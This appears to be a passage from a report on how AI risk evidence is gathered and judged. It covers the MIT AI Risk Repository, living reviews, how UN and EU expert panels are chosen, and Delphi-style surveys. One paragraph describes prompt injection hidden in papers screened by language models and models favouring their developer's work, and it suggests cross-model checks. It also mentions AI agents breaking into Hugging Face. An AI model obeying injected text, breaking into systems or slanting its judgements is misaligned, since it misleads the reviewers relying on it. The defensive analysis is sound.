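For each document Slattery and colleagues included, a researcher copied out the risks, keeping the original wording where possible. A single reviewer then coded each risk by cause and by type of harm. The causal codes record whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it arises before or after release. The codes for type of harm cover seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse, with 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people code each entry would reduce errors, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way.

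#### How often it changes

After the first search, the team updated the repository from suggestions by experts and the public, accepting 31 of the 122 it received. Relying on suggestions is less thorough than Cochrane's method, in which a team repeats the full search every month, and it favours documents whose authors or readers know about the repository.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) announced quarterly updates for 2025. Two appeared, in April and December. Slattery and colleagues now describe a twice-yearly cycle, but in August 2026 the initiative's guide to its resources listed no version after December 2025.

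New versions also add old documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine documents added in the December version, five of them from 2024 or earlier. One of these was a discussion paper the UK government published for the Bletchley summit in 2023. The announcement gives a total of more than 1,700 risks at the top, but the standard description further down still gives the previous version's figures of 1,600 risks from 65 documents, which a reader could cite by mistake.

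#### A catalogue is not a judgement

A risk enters the repository if an eligible document names it, even if no one has shown that it occurs. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. They carry out the search, screening and extraction steps of a living review, but do not appraise the evidence.

The number of documents that mention a risk is no substitute for that appraisal, because authors borrow from earlier lists and new dangers take time to reach those lists. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting, yet a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A minister who ranked risks by how often they appear would have put interactions between AI systems near the bottom.

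The initiative's database of safeguards has the same limit. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 actions from 13 well-known documents, which they chose by judgement rather than systematic search. Two of them, from the US standards institute and the UK government, supplied 373 entries, or 45%. The first *International AI Safety Report* supplied 26. These totals reflect how finely each document divides its advice. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not evaluate whether the actions work or what they cost.

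In its guide for language models, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks the models to check the current page before giving exact counts and to distinguish mitigation actions from evidence of how well they work. Both are good advice for human readers too. A panel can best use the repository as a checklist for finding subjects its draft has left out, before anyone weighs the evidence on them.

### A network of shared databases

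Research groups often separately screen and extract data from the same studies. Reynolds and his co-authors propose that a range of institutions instead host a network of continually updated evidence databases, each covering a broad subject. Reviewers could then answer a specific question very quickly, because they would start from findings that others had already collected and checked. AI could help build the databases.

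Turner and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for policy, in which teams in different countries would produce shorter documents from one central living review to inform their own decisions. In AI safety, a shared database of safeguard tests could supply evidence to the *International AI Safety Report*, the UN panel and national institutes, each of which would still draw its own conclusions.

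The proposed network is largely a response to fake papers written with AI. When a journal retracts a paper today, every team that used it has to notice and correct its own review. With a shared database, one correction could reach them all. But a shared database also spreads mistakes. If 40 reviews draw on it and a convincing fake gets in, all 40 are wrong, and their agreement looks like confirmation. A network would therefore need some reviewers who check the original studies, and a record of which reviews used which entries.

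The network would also do little about undetected fake studies, because a better database would not provide the raw data or the reply from a study's authors that may be needed to decide whether the study took place.

### What it costs to keep a review alive

Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, evaluated six pilot reviews, three of them from Cochrane. They interviewed 27 authors, editors and other participants up to three times between September 2017 and August 2018. Cochrane concluded that the approach was acceptable and feasible, but noted in 2019 that no study had compared the cost of living reviews with that of occasional large updates. A one-year pilot also provides little evidence about whether people will still be screening papers in the fourth year.

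If the 10,000 papers in the invented case arrive evenly over a year, the tool passes about 57 a month. Two people screening all of them need about six hours between them, and reading the 16 relevant papers takes another 32 hours. That is roughly one person's working week each month, before anyone extracts data, appraises the studies or revises the text. The work continues for as long as the review is kept current, and *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, a guide from the pandemic, warns teams to expect more papers with each update. Tired reviewers make more mistakes, and irrelevant papers look much alike.

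Funders prefer projects with an end date, and universities reward new papers more than the upkeep of old ones. Slattery and colleagues, whose repository had a grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, admit that it depends on continued institutional support and promise to announce on the website if it becomes a static archive. Every living review needs a promise like that, because readers can't otherwise tell an abandoned review from a current one with nothing new to report. The Lanzhou team went further and set conditions for stopping, including a conclusive answer, a year without new studies and a lack of money.

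#### Conclusions that move too often

Officials need a stable text to cite. If a review calls a safeguard effective in March, doubtful in April and effective again in June, a regulator who relied on the March version will have trouble defending the decision. Numbered versions with permanent copies give officials a fixed text to cite, but don't help them decide whether to act now or wait for the next version.

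Some of the movement may be due to chance. If a safeguard has no effect and a team tests the combined data at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches of results, the team has about a 19% chance of wrongly reporting an effect at least once. Medical reviewers can use trial sequential analysis, which requires stronger evidence in early tests. A simpler rule for an AI panel would be to search every month but change a headline conclusion only when two independent studies support the change, with an exception for urgent warnings.

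#### Language models judging research on language models

Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to extract safeguards from their documents. The models sometimes invented entries, merged several into one or left some out, so people did the extraction. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, and a person reviewed every suggestion. Newer models may do better, but a team would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

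Using a language model to screen AI safety papers raises problems that a review of heart drugs does not have. A paper on attacks may quote text designed to make a language model ignore its instructions, and the model screening the paper might follow that text. A model may also rate research on its own developer's products too favorably, or have the same blind spot that a paper reports. If the developer updates the model midyear, the screening criteria change without anyone deciding to change them.

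Teams can deal with the last problem by running a fixed model on their own computers, as the conservation team did. To address the others, they could screen with models from two developers and have people read every paper the models disagree on. They could also compare how often each model rejects papers that criticise its developer. These checks would miss errors that both models make, so people would still have to read some of the papers that both rejected.

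## How experts are chosen

Software can shorten the reading, but experts still have to decide what the evidence means. Choosing those experts adds to the lag and determines what kinds of knowledge a panel has for as long as its members serve.

### Five routes onto a panel

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government nomination | Each government, by its own standards | As long as the slowest government needs | Critics of their own government, and experts from countries without a seat |
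| Open call with official appointment | Officials draw up a list, and an executive or assembly approves it | 20 weeks for the UN panel, 50 for the EU panel | People who can't spare the time or who exceed a quota |
| Selection by a chair | The chair and close colleagues | Days or weeks | People the chair does not know |
| Sampling conference authors | Organisers set a rule for whom to invite | Weeks | People who do not publish, and experts in other fields |
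| Peer or self-nomination | Colleagues, or the experts themselves | Weeks | People outside the first nominators' circle, or too busy to apply |

The times in the last three rows are rough estimates. Most bodies combine several routes. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, has nominated advisers and a separate team of writers. Bengio and colleagues list Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among the countries that nominated advisers. Of the 33 writers under Bengio, 31 gave an affiliation, nearly all in North America or Europe.

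A team that doesn't reserve seats for particular countries can choose people for their skill and availability, but it tends to draw on the networks of those already involved. Nomination brings in experts from more countries, though in this case the nominees could only comment on what the narrower group had written.

Surveys often use simpler methods to choose experts. AI Impacts, a research group, invites people who have published at leading AI conferences. This rule is easy to check and stops organisers from filling a survey with friends. But companies build most of the notable models and publish only a small share of the research. Although their share is probably higher at the leading conferences, a sample of published researchers will still miss many of the people who build and test the newest models.

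Peer nomination can reach people who publish little, but the result depends on who makes the first nominations. If ten experts from one research community each name three others, and nine in ten of their choices come from that community, only three of the 30 nominations go to outsiders, even if outsiders make up half the field. Starting with people from several communities reduces the problem.

### An open call and a vote at the UN

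In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments asked the Secretary-General to recommend 40 people based on expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. They excluded UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The Secretary-General also had to consider governments' nominations, so the open call was partly a nomination process.

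The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations reported over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates.

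The Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The United States objected to the panel itself, which has two American members, calling it a significant overreach of the UN's mandate.

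Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, citing his links to state institutions, including a management post at a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding support from the other 39 nominees.

The 40 members come from 37 countries, and 19 are women. Some work outside their home countries. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two Americans, yet eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, including those from Senegal, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They may know their home countries well, but they share an academic environment that the nationality figures do not show.

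The work is also unpaid, which favours people with secure jobs and employers who will give them the time. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for applications in English, which favours people who write it well.

### Quotas and independence in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, chooses the scientific panel that helps it enforce the AI Act. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members and reserves at least four fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these countries gets between one and three members, provided it has qualified applicants and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one from the under-represented gender.

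The quotas shaped who was chosen. The list published by the European Commission has at least one expert from each of the 27 EU countries. Experts from countries without reserved seats, including the United States, Britain and China, could fill at most 12 places, and they filled 11.

The Commission opened its call for applications on 16 June 2025, closed it on 14 September and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The process took 50 weeks, compared with 20 at the UN, even though the Commission didn't need an assembly vote. The UN vote added little delay, since the Assembly approved the list eight days after UN News (2026) covered its announcement on 4 February. Most of the time went on collecting and reviewing applications.

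An open call may not bring in many new people. Ten of the EU's 60 experts belong to ELLIS, a network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Ten of the 60 are also credited in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*: its chair, a chapter lead, a writer, a senior adviser and six informal reviewers. Bengio belongs to all three bodies. The overlap may only mean that few people are qualified, but it makes agreement between the bodies less informative.

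### What counts as expertise in a young field

In an established field, selectors can look for senior posts and a long list of publications. But someone who began a doctorate on systems like ChatGPT when it came out in November 2022 may only just have finished. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) allowed applicants to offer equivalent experience instead of a PhD. They had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, including testing models, cyberattacks and measuring the computing power used in training.

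Publications are the easiest credential to check, but they show what someone was working on a year or more ago. Hands-on work with frontier models is a more current credential. Someone who has tested these models knows, for example, how much a score depends on the software around the model. But most people with this experience work for developers or for the few organisations that get early access to the models.

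Some experts contribute knowledge of the threatened domain, and they don't need to know much about how language models work. A virologist can say whether a laboratory step that a chatbot explains well is one that stops novices. An engineer who runs a power grid can say what an attacker could do after breaking in. People with policy experience know which findings a minister could act on and how certain the evidence must be, though they may also be more inclined to avoid politically awkward conclusions.

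A panel judging whether a new model helps novices make a biological weapon needs a mix of machine learning researchers, people who have tested such models, and biologists. Choosing members by their AI publications would mostly select machine learning professors, few of whom have worked with viruses in a laboratory. Choosing by testing experience would bring in many company employees, and choosing by knowledge of biology would bring in people who might overestimate or underestimate the model's abilities. The usual quotas for nationality and gender do not ensure this mix.

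The EU's criteria show how easily a selection process can exclude experts who don't study AI. The Commission listed biological risks among its eight areas, but it also required "proven scientific impact" in AI research or the study of AI's effects. A leading virologist who had never written about AI would have struggled to qualify.

The UN sought a wider range of people for its panel, as the panel's broader mandate requires. Members include a specialist in children's rights, a philosopher, a journalist and a physicist who studies radiation in space. The panel has only 40 seats, so this breadth leaves few people for any narrow technical question. To address this, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that the UN reserve some seats for subjects such as AI risk before choosing anyone.

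### People who work for AI companies

AI developers' employees often see test results before anyone else, but their companies have a stake in an assessment's conclusions. The EU panel excludes these employees, the UN panel includes them but requires them to disclose their interests, and the *International AI Safety Report* uses them only as reviewers.

#### Excluding them

During their term, members of the EU panel may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Applicants must declare jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years, including funding to their institution. They must also declare current investments above a set amount and relevant interests of close family members. The Commission publishes members' declarations. Companies can take part in a separate Advisory Forum, which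 has 174 members from industry, universities and civil society, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026).

The case for excluding company employees applies even to honest ones. A company scientist may be right that their employer's model is safe, but readers will still wonder whether salary or shares affected the judgement. The employee may also be unable to share the evidence that makes them valuable, in which case the panel would have the conflict of interest without the information.

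Excluding AI developers' employees makes the panel's knowledge less up to date. Former employees can still serve, but their inside knowledge ages. If capabilities double every four months, someone who left a developer a year ago last worked on models with an eighth of today's capability by that measure. A strict ban on contracts could also exclude independent testers, who often need agreements with developers to get access. The Commission's narrower wording allows them to serve. The *International AI Safety Report* lists one panel member, Charlotte Stix, as a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour.

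Exclusion does not remove every conflict of interest either. Academics may depend on company grants or hope to work for a developer, and experts who have spent years warning about a risk have a reputation to protect.

#### Including them with disclosure

Five members of the UN panel work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. None of the published profiles mentions OpenAI or Anthropic, so the panel has some conflicts of interest but no insider at either of these leading developers.

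Supporters of inclusion can point out that five people cannot outvote 35, and that insiders can correct mistakes while the text is being written. Disclosure also lets readers decide how far to discount a member's view. The resolution by the United Nations (2025) requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, though an early draft only encouraged them to disclose.

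But members can disclose their interests to the UN without the public seeing them. In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had published no individual declarations, though they stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They cited the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' forms, as a stricter model. They also wanted a standing committee that could require members to withdraw from some discussions, and they wanted to know how much each of the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) had given.

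The argument that five cannot outvote 35 also assumes that the panel votes. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Ressa said at the launch of the preliminary report that members had built "toward the center" and that the most contested findings had needed the most negotiation. When a group seeks consensus, a few determined members can soften a sentence without a majority. There is no public sign that company employees did this, but outsiders could not easily tell without published declarations or records of the discussions.

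#### Using them only as reviewers

The *International AI Safety Report* lists no major AI developer among its writers' affiliations, though several developers commented on the draft. The writers can use corrections from people who know the products and ignore self-serving arguments. But reviewers respond to what is already in the draft, and a company has little reason to volunteer an unpublished result that would make its model look worse.

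Morse and colleagues suggested asking earlier. Their proposal kept current employees of companies and governments off the core committee but set up an industry council that would meet with the committee at least three times a year. It also allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. They expected companies to share more if the meetings were regular.

Excluding AI companies' current employees from the final judgement seems the best default, because a panel can get evidence from them without giving them a say in the decision. It can question them at hearings, as the EU panel may do, and publish the conclusions. This works less well for confidential results, which companies may refuse to discuss in any setting.

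### Fixed terms and slow appointments

All 40 members of the UN panel serve until 11 February 2029. EU members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. A panel's mix of skills reflects what selectors thought important when they chose its members from those who had applied by the deadline. Over a term, the average time since that deadline is *P* + *T*/2, where *P* is the time from the deadline to appointment and *T* is the length of the term. The same formula gives the age of evidence in a periodic report.

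| Panel | Deadline to appointment | Term | Average age of the applicant pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 3.4 months | 36 months | 21 months |
| EU | 8.5 months | 24 months | 21 months |

The EU's slower appointments cancel out the benefit of its shorter term. Members keep learning, so their knowledge is not 21 months old. But a panel may find that it needs a virologist or a grid engineer, and a machine learning professor cannot become either in a few months.

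*Rotating seats* would help a panel add new skills. If the UN replaced a third of the members each year, a newly needed specialist would wait an average of six months for the next intake instead of 18, not counting the time for selection. Members would still serve three years, and the panel would always keep some experienced people. But the General Assembly would have to vote every year, and each vote could lead to a political dispute.

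*Standing rosters* save time because the selectors do much of the checking in advance. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants it did not appoint, who must update their declarations of interest before joining the list. But it uses the list to replace members who leave, not to add new specialists, and everyone on the list applied by September 2025. The UN resolution provides for no such list, although the more than 2,500 unsuccessful applicants would be an obvious starting point.

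*Short-term specialist groups* are the quickest remedy. The UN panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. At the EU panel, the Commission can consult the chair and appoint one member to lead a task and two more to contribute. This makes good use of the panel's existing expertise but adds none from outside. A standing panel can also meet when events require it. The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and self-improving AI systems.

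These groups have the same weakness as selection by a chair, because people in a hurry call colleagues they already know. Choosing from a roster with checked declarations would reduce that risk and still take only days. Faster selection could save a lot of time. Ressa said the UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, roughly a third of the time the UN had spent choosing the members.

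### Whether composition changes the conclusions

Tucker and colleagues suspect that the panel's membership influenced the UN's preliminary report. They note that the report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The concern is reasonable, but they had no panel with different members for comparison. The panel may have emphasised those risks because the evidence supported doing so.

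Ressa said that differences between countries were not the hardest part of her own panel's work, and that scientists from every region had reached the same conclusions from the same evidence. But members who had negotiated a shared text might remember it as agreement. If she is right, geographical quotas do more for a panel's legitimacy than for its findings, and the balance of disciplines and employers deserves more attention.

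Comparing existing reports does not show whether the way experts are chosen affects a report's conclusions. The UN panel sounded more worried about loss of control than the *International AI Safety Report* had five months earlier, but the panel also had newer evidence and a different mandate.

A small change in a panel's membership could change its estimate substantially. Suppose a panel of 40 estimates the chance of some harm, and every computer scientist says 20% while every biologist says 5%. With 21 computer scientists and 19 biologists, the median estimate is 20%. Replacing two of the computer scientists with biologists lowers it to 5%. Real opinions overlap much more than this, so the effect would usually be smaller. It would be largest when disciplines disagree sharply and the panel is evenly divided between them.

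A panel could test, with little extra work, how much its findings depend on who its members are. Members would vote anonymously on each main finding, recording only their field and type of employer. The secretariat could then publish the results with and without each group, merging any group so small that its members could be identified. Readers would see whether a finding depended on the votes of company employees or of one discipline. The test could not show what groups missing from the panel would have said, so the panel would also have to put the same questions to some people from those groups.

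## Structured elicitation: turning expert judgements into estimates

A well-chosen panel can still give a poor estimate if its members read the question differently or defer to the most senior member. Structured elicitation reduces both problems by setting in advance how experts answer, see each other's answers and revise their own. An assessment can use the resulting estimate where no measurement exists, but the estimate depends heavily on who answers and how the organisers combine the answers.

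### When judgement can replace missing data

Elicitation works best when experts know things that nobody has yet put into a study. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how long hospitals would take to recover from a cyberattack run by AI agents. Even if no such attack has happened, the ministry can ask engineers who have restored hospital networks after ordinary attacks and model testers who know which steps an agent can carry out. Together they could give the ministry a usable range of recovery times within weeks.

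Structured elicitation is weaker when experts have less relevant experience to draw on. In a study of 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical base rates, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers also disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in AI ability are, and they cannot yet say whether new methods will make these jumps easier to forecast. Surveys can record this disagreement, but adding respondents will not resolve it.

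Elicitation cannot settle disputes about values either. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts who disagree about who is vulnerable to a risk mostly disagree about facts, which better evidence could resolve. Those who disagree about who is responsible often disagree about where liability ought to lie, so averaging their answers measures opinion rather than estimating a fact. Elicitation is also only a stopgap where a direct test is possible. METR can measure a new model in a week or two, after which experts' earlier estimates are useful mainly for judging how accurate those experts were.

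Adding experts also helps less than it seems to. Averaging cancels errors only if the experts make them independently, and AI researchers mostly read the same benchmark results and company announcements. If all experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* experts is as good as the average of

*n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 272 experts are worth about ten independent experts. With 0.3, they are worth about three.

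### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

In a Delphi study, the organisers send every expert the same questions and definitions. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers remove the names, summarise the answers and send them back with the reasons, and the experts answer again. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. The experts don't have to meet, so a study can include hundreds of people in many countries.

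The IDEA protocol is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research the question and privately write down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for evidence and checks that they are all answering the same question. Next, each expert privately makes a second estimate. Finally, the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree on a number.

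| Source of error | What Delphi does about it | What IDEA does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to senior or forceful colleagues | Hides who gave which answer | Keeps estimates private, though the discussion may reveal who thinks what |
| Different readings of the question | Lets written reasons expose them | Lets the facilitator clear them up at once |
| Anchoring on the first number that comes to mind | Collects first answers before experts see anyone else's | Asks for the lowest and highest values before the best guess |
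| Overconfidence | Shows experts how far their colleagues' answers differ | Asks how sure they are that their range contains the truth |
| Pressure to agree | Keeps answers anonymous, though everyone can see the group's result | Does not ask for consensus |
| A mistake that the whole panel shares | Very little | Very little, unless someone brings in outside evidence |

IDEA's question about confidence also makes ranges comparable. For example, one expert thinks that time horizons double every 6 months, gives a range of 4 to 10 months, and is 60% sure that the range contains the true value. A second expert gives a range with 90% confidence. The organisers can multiply the distance from the first expert's best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, or 1.5, which widens the range to 3 to 12 months. This is only a rule of thumb, but without it the first expert could look more certain than the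 second just for reporting a 60% range instead of a 90% one.

IDEA suits a small panel that can meet within a few days. Saeri and colleagues used Delphi because 272 people could not have a useful conversation about 24 risks.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Participants needed either two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. All but three of the 272 had the two years' experience. Saeri and colleagues emailed people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public self-nomination form and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two routes, where 826 invitations produced 163 completed surveys, or 20%. The response rate for the other two routes, which produced about 109 participants,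 is unknown.

The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Nine worked for frontier AI companies. The experts answered the first round in September 2025, the second in October and the third in November, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three.

The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository's subdomains. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030. An expert who put 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 40 on substantial, 25 on severe and 5 on catastrophic gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 2.95 out of 5. Experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming they add sensible, cost-effective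 ones ("pragmatic mitigations").

#### What the experts estimated

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
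| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was above 10% for five: three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk's average fell below 5%. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, so a single expert could move that average by almost three percentage points.

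The order of the top five means little, because their mean severities differ by only 0.05. Averaging the levels also treats the steps between them as equal, though "substantial" harm meant up to 99 deaths, "severe" up to a million and "catastrophic" more than a million. The answers of an expert who is certain of severe harm and one who is evenly split between substantial and catastrophic harm both average to 4.

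"Catastrophic" also covered financial losses above $100 billion and comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. A minister may hear "catastrophe" and picture a million deaths, while the experts who gave the estimate may have been thinking of money. The scale also had a gap, since a $50 billion loss was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

All 272 experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, and no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th for severity. This difference may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields but could choose any risk as a top concern.

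#### The consensus rule

Saeri and colleagues also asked how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. They counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% fell on the median. Their supplement gives the 60% threshold as 50%, which could change which ratings qualify.

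The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They saw information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors.

For the groups' vulnerability, 81% of ratings with a median of 5 met the consensus rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most at the extremes, but the rule itself may account for some of this. If the median is 5, about half the experts must have chosen 5, so the rating automatically passes or nearly passes the second condition, whereas answers with a median of 3 can spread out on both sides. The first condition has the opposite effect. It is harder to meet at 5, because only two levels lie within one point of 5, compared with three for a median of 3.

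For severity, Saeri and colleagues reported the average of the experts' distributions rather than applying a consensus rule. They said the experts differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe.

#### Limits

The participants were specialists in AI risk with no known record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters did. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried about it than those who don't volunteer. The participants judged how bad each risk could be, but not which safeguards would work or what they would cost.

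Saeri and colleagues say their estimates agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since a forecast of 1% would count as agreeing with one of 10%.

In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers caution against combining the separate probabilities into a single figure. The risks overlap, so one event, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, could count under several of them. If there were eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The study did not ask for a combined probability, so it does not support that figure or any other total.

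### How the pooling rule changes the answer

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several estimates into one. If two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 40% and 2%, the arithmetic mean is 21%. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by first converting each probability *p* to odds, *p/(1 − p)*, which gives 0.667 and 0.0204. The square root of their product is 0.117, which converts back to a probability of 0.117/1.117, or about 10%. With *n* experts, the method takes the *n*th root of the product of all their odds.

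Which mean to use depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the two is right and nobody can tell which, the arithmetic mean, 21%, is the right estimate. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both have judged the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength at random. It is also much more sensitive to very small probabilities. If the second expert says 0.2% instead of 2%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 21% to 20%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 10% to 3.5%.

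That sensitivity is a problem when someone answers zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the organisers have to replace it with a small number, and their choice can determine the result. If the experts say 40% and 0%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled estimate of 8%, while replacing it with 0.1% gives 2.5%. In a study where experts spread 100 points over five levels, some may well put none on catastrophe.

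A panel that combines its experts' estimates using the geometric mean of odds can update its published figure without asking the experts again, provided they would all have judged the new evidence the same way. Suppose two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 40% and 2%, and both judge that new evidence triples the odds. Their estimates rise to 67% and 6%, and the arithmetic mean rises from 21% to 36%. Applying the same evidence directly to the old mean of 21% gives 44%. With the geometric mean of odds, both methods give 26%.

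The choice between median and mean can greatly change a survey's result. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from the same 1,321 replies, and a newspaper could truthfully report either figure as what AI researchers think.

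#### What this means for the 10% level

All of Saeri and colleagues' probabilities are arithmetic means. If 20 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% and the other 80 put it at 3%, the mean is 12.4%, close to the study's figure for false information. But the geometric mean of the odds is about 6%, and the median is 3%. Only the mean is above the 10% level, even though 80 of the experts think the chance is far below it.

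The real answers may be less lopsided. Since the data are public, anyone can check how many of the 18 risks would stay above 10% under a rule other than averaging. Until someone does, an assessment that cites the 18 should say that the figure comes from averaging and that a minority of high estimates may have raised it.

Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below it. But they also write that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. In the press release, their co-author Neil Thompson compares it with the level of risk that the nuclear power and aviation industries would accept. These comparisons require a better-supported number, because engineers in those industries can base their estimates partly on records of component failures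 and accidents. The study gives good reason to investigate the highest-rated risks first, but a regulator should not treat 10% as a measured failure rate.

### One-off surveys

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, ran its survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

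Respondents gave a median date of 2042 for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. The median answer to the extinction question rose to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of that question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. The respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any later model. Readers in September 2026 might mistake these old opinions for reactions to that summer's incidents.

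The wording of the questions matters even more than the delay. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, the date for a 50% chance was 2042. The date moved to 2098 when the question was about machines taking over every occupation, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, which may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

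The survey also has strengths. In her FAQ on its methodology, Grace explains that the invitations describe the topic vaguely so that people worried about AI risk are not especially likely to respond. Most respondents are paid, and random groups answer different versions of the same question. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else. That result therefore did not come from a small group of alarmed specialists.

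Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends the survey because it disproved the common claim that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction, and because policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, often without saying so. These are good reasons to use the survey to decide which questions deserve more work, but not to plan around 2042.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes its survey series as the largest and longest-running of its kind. But each round mostly reaches different people, so a change in the median may reflect a change in opinion or in who responded. For example, the median forecast for machines doing every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, but AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six between those rounds.

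### A standing panel

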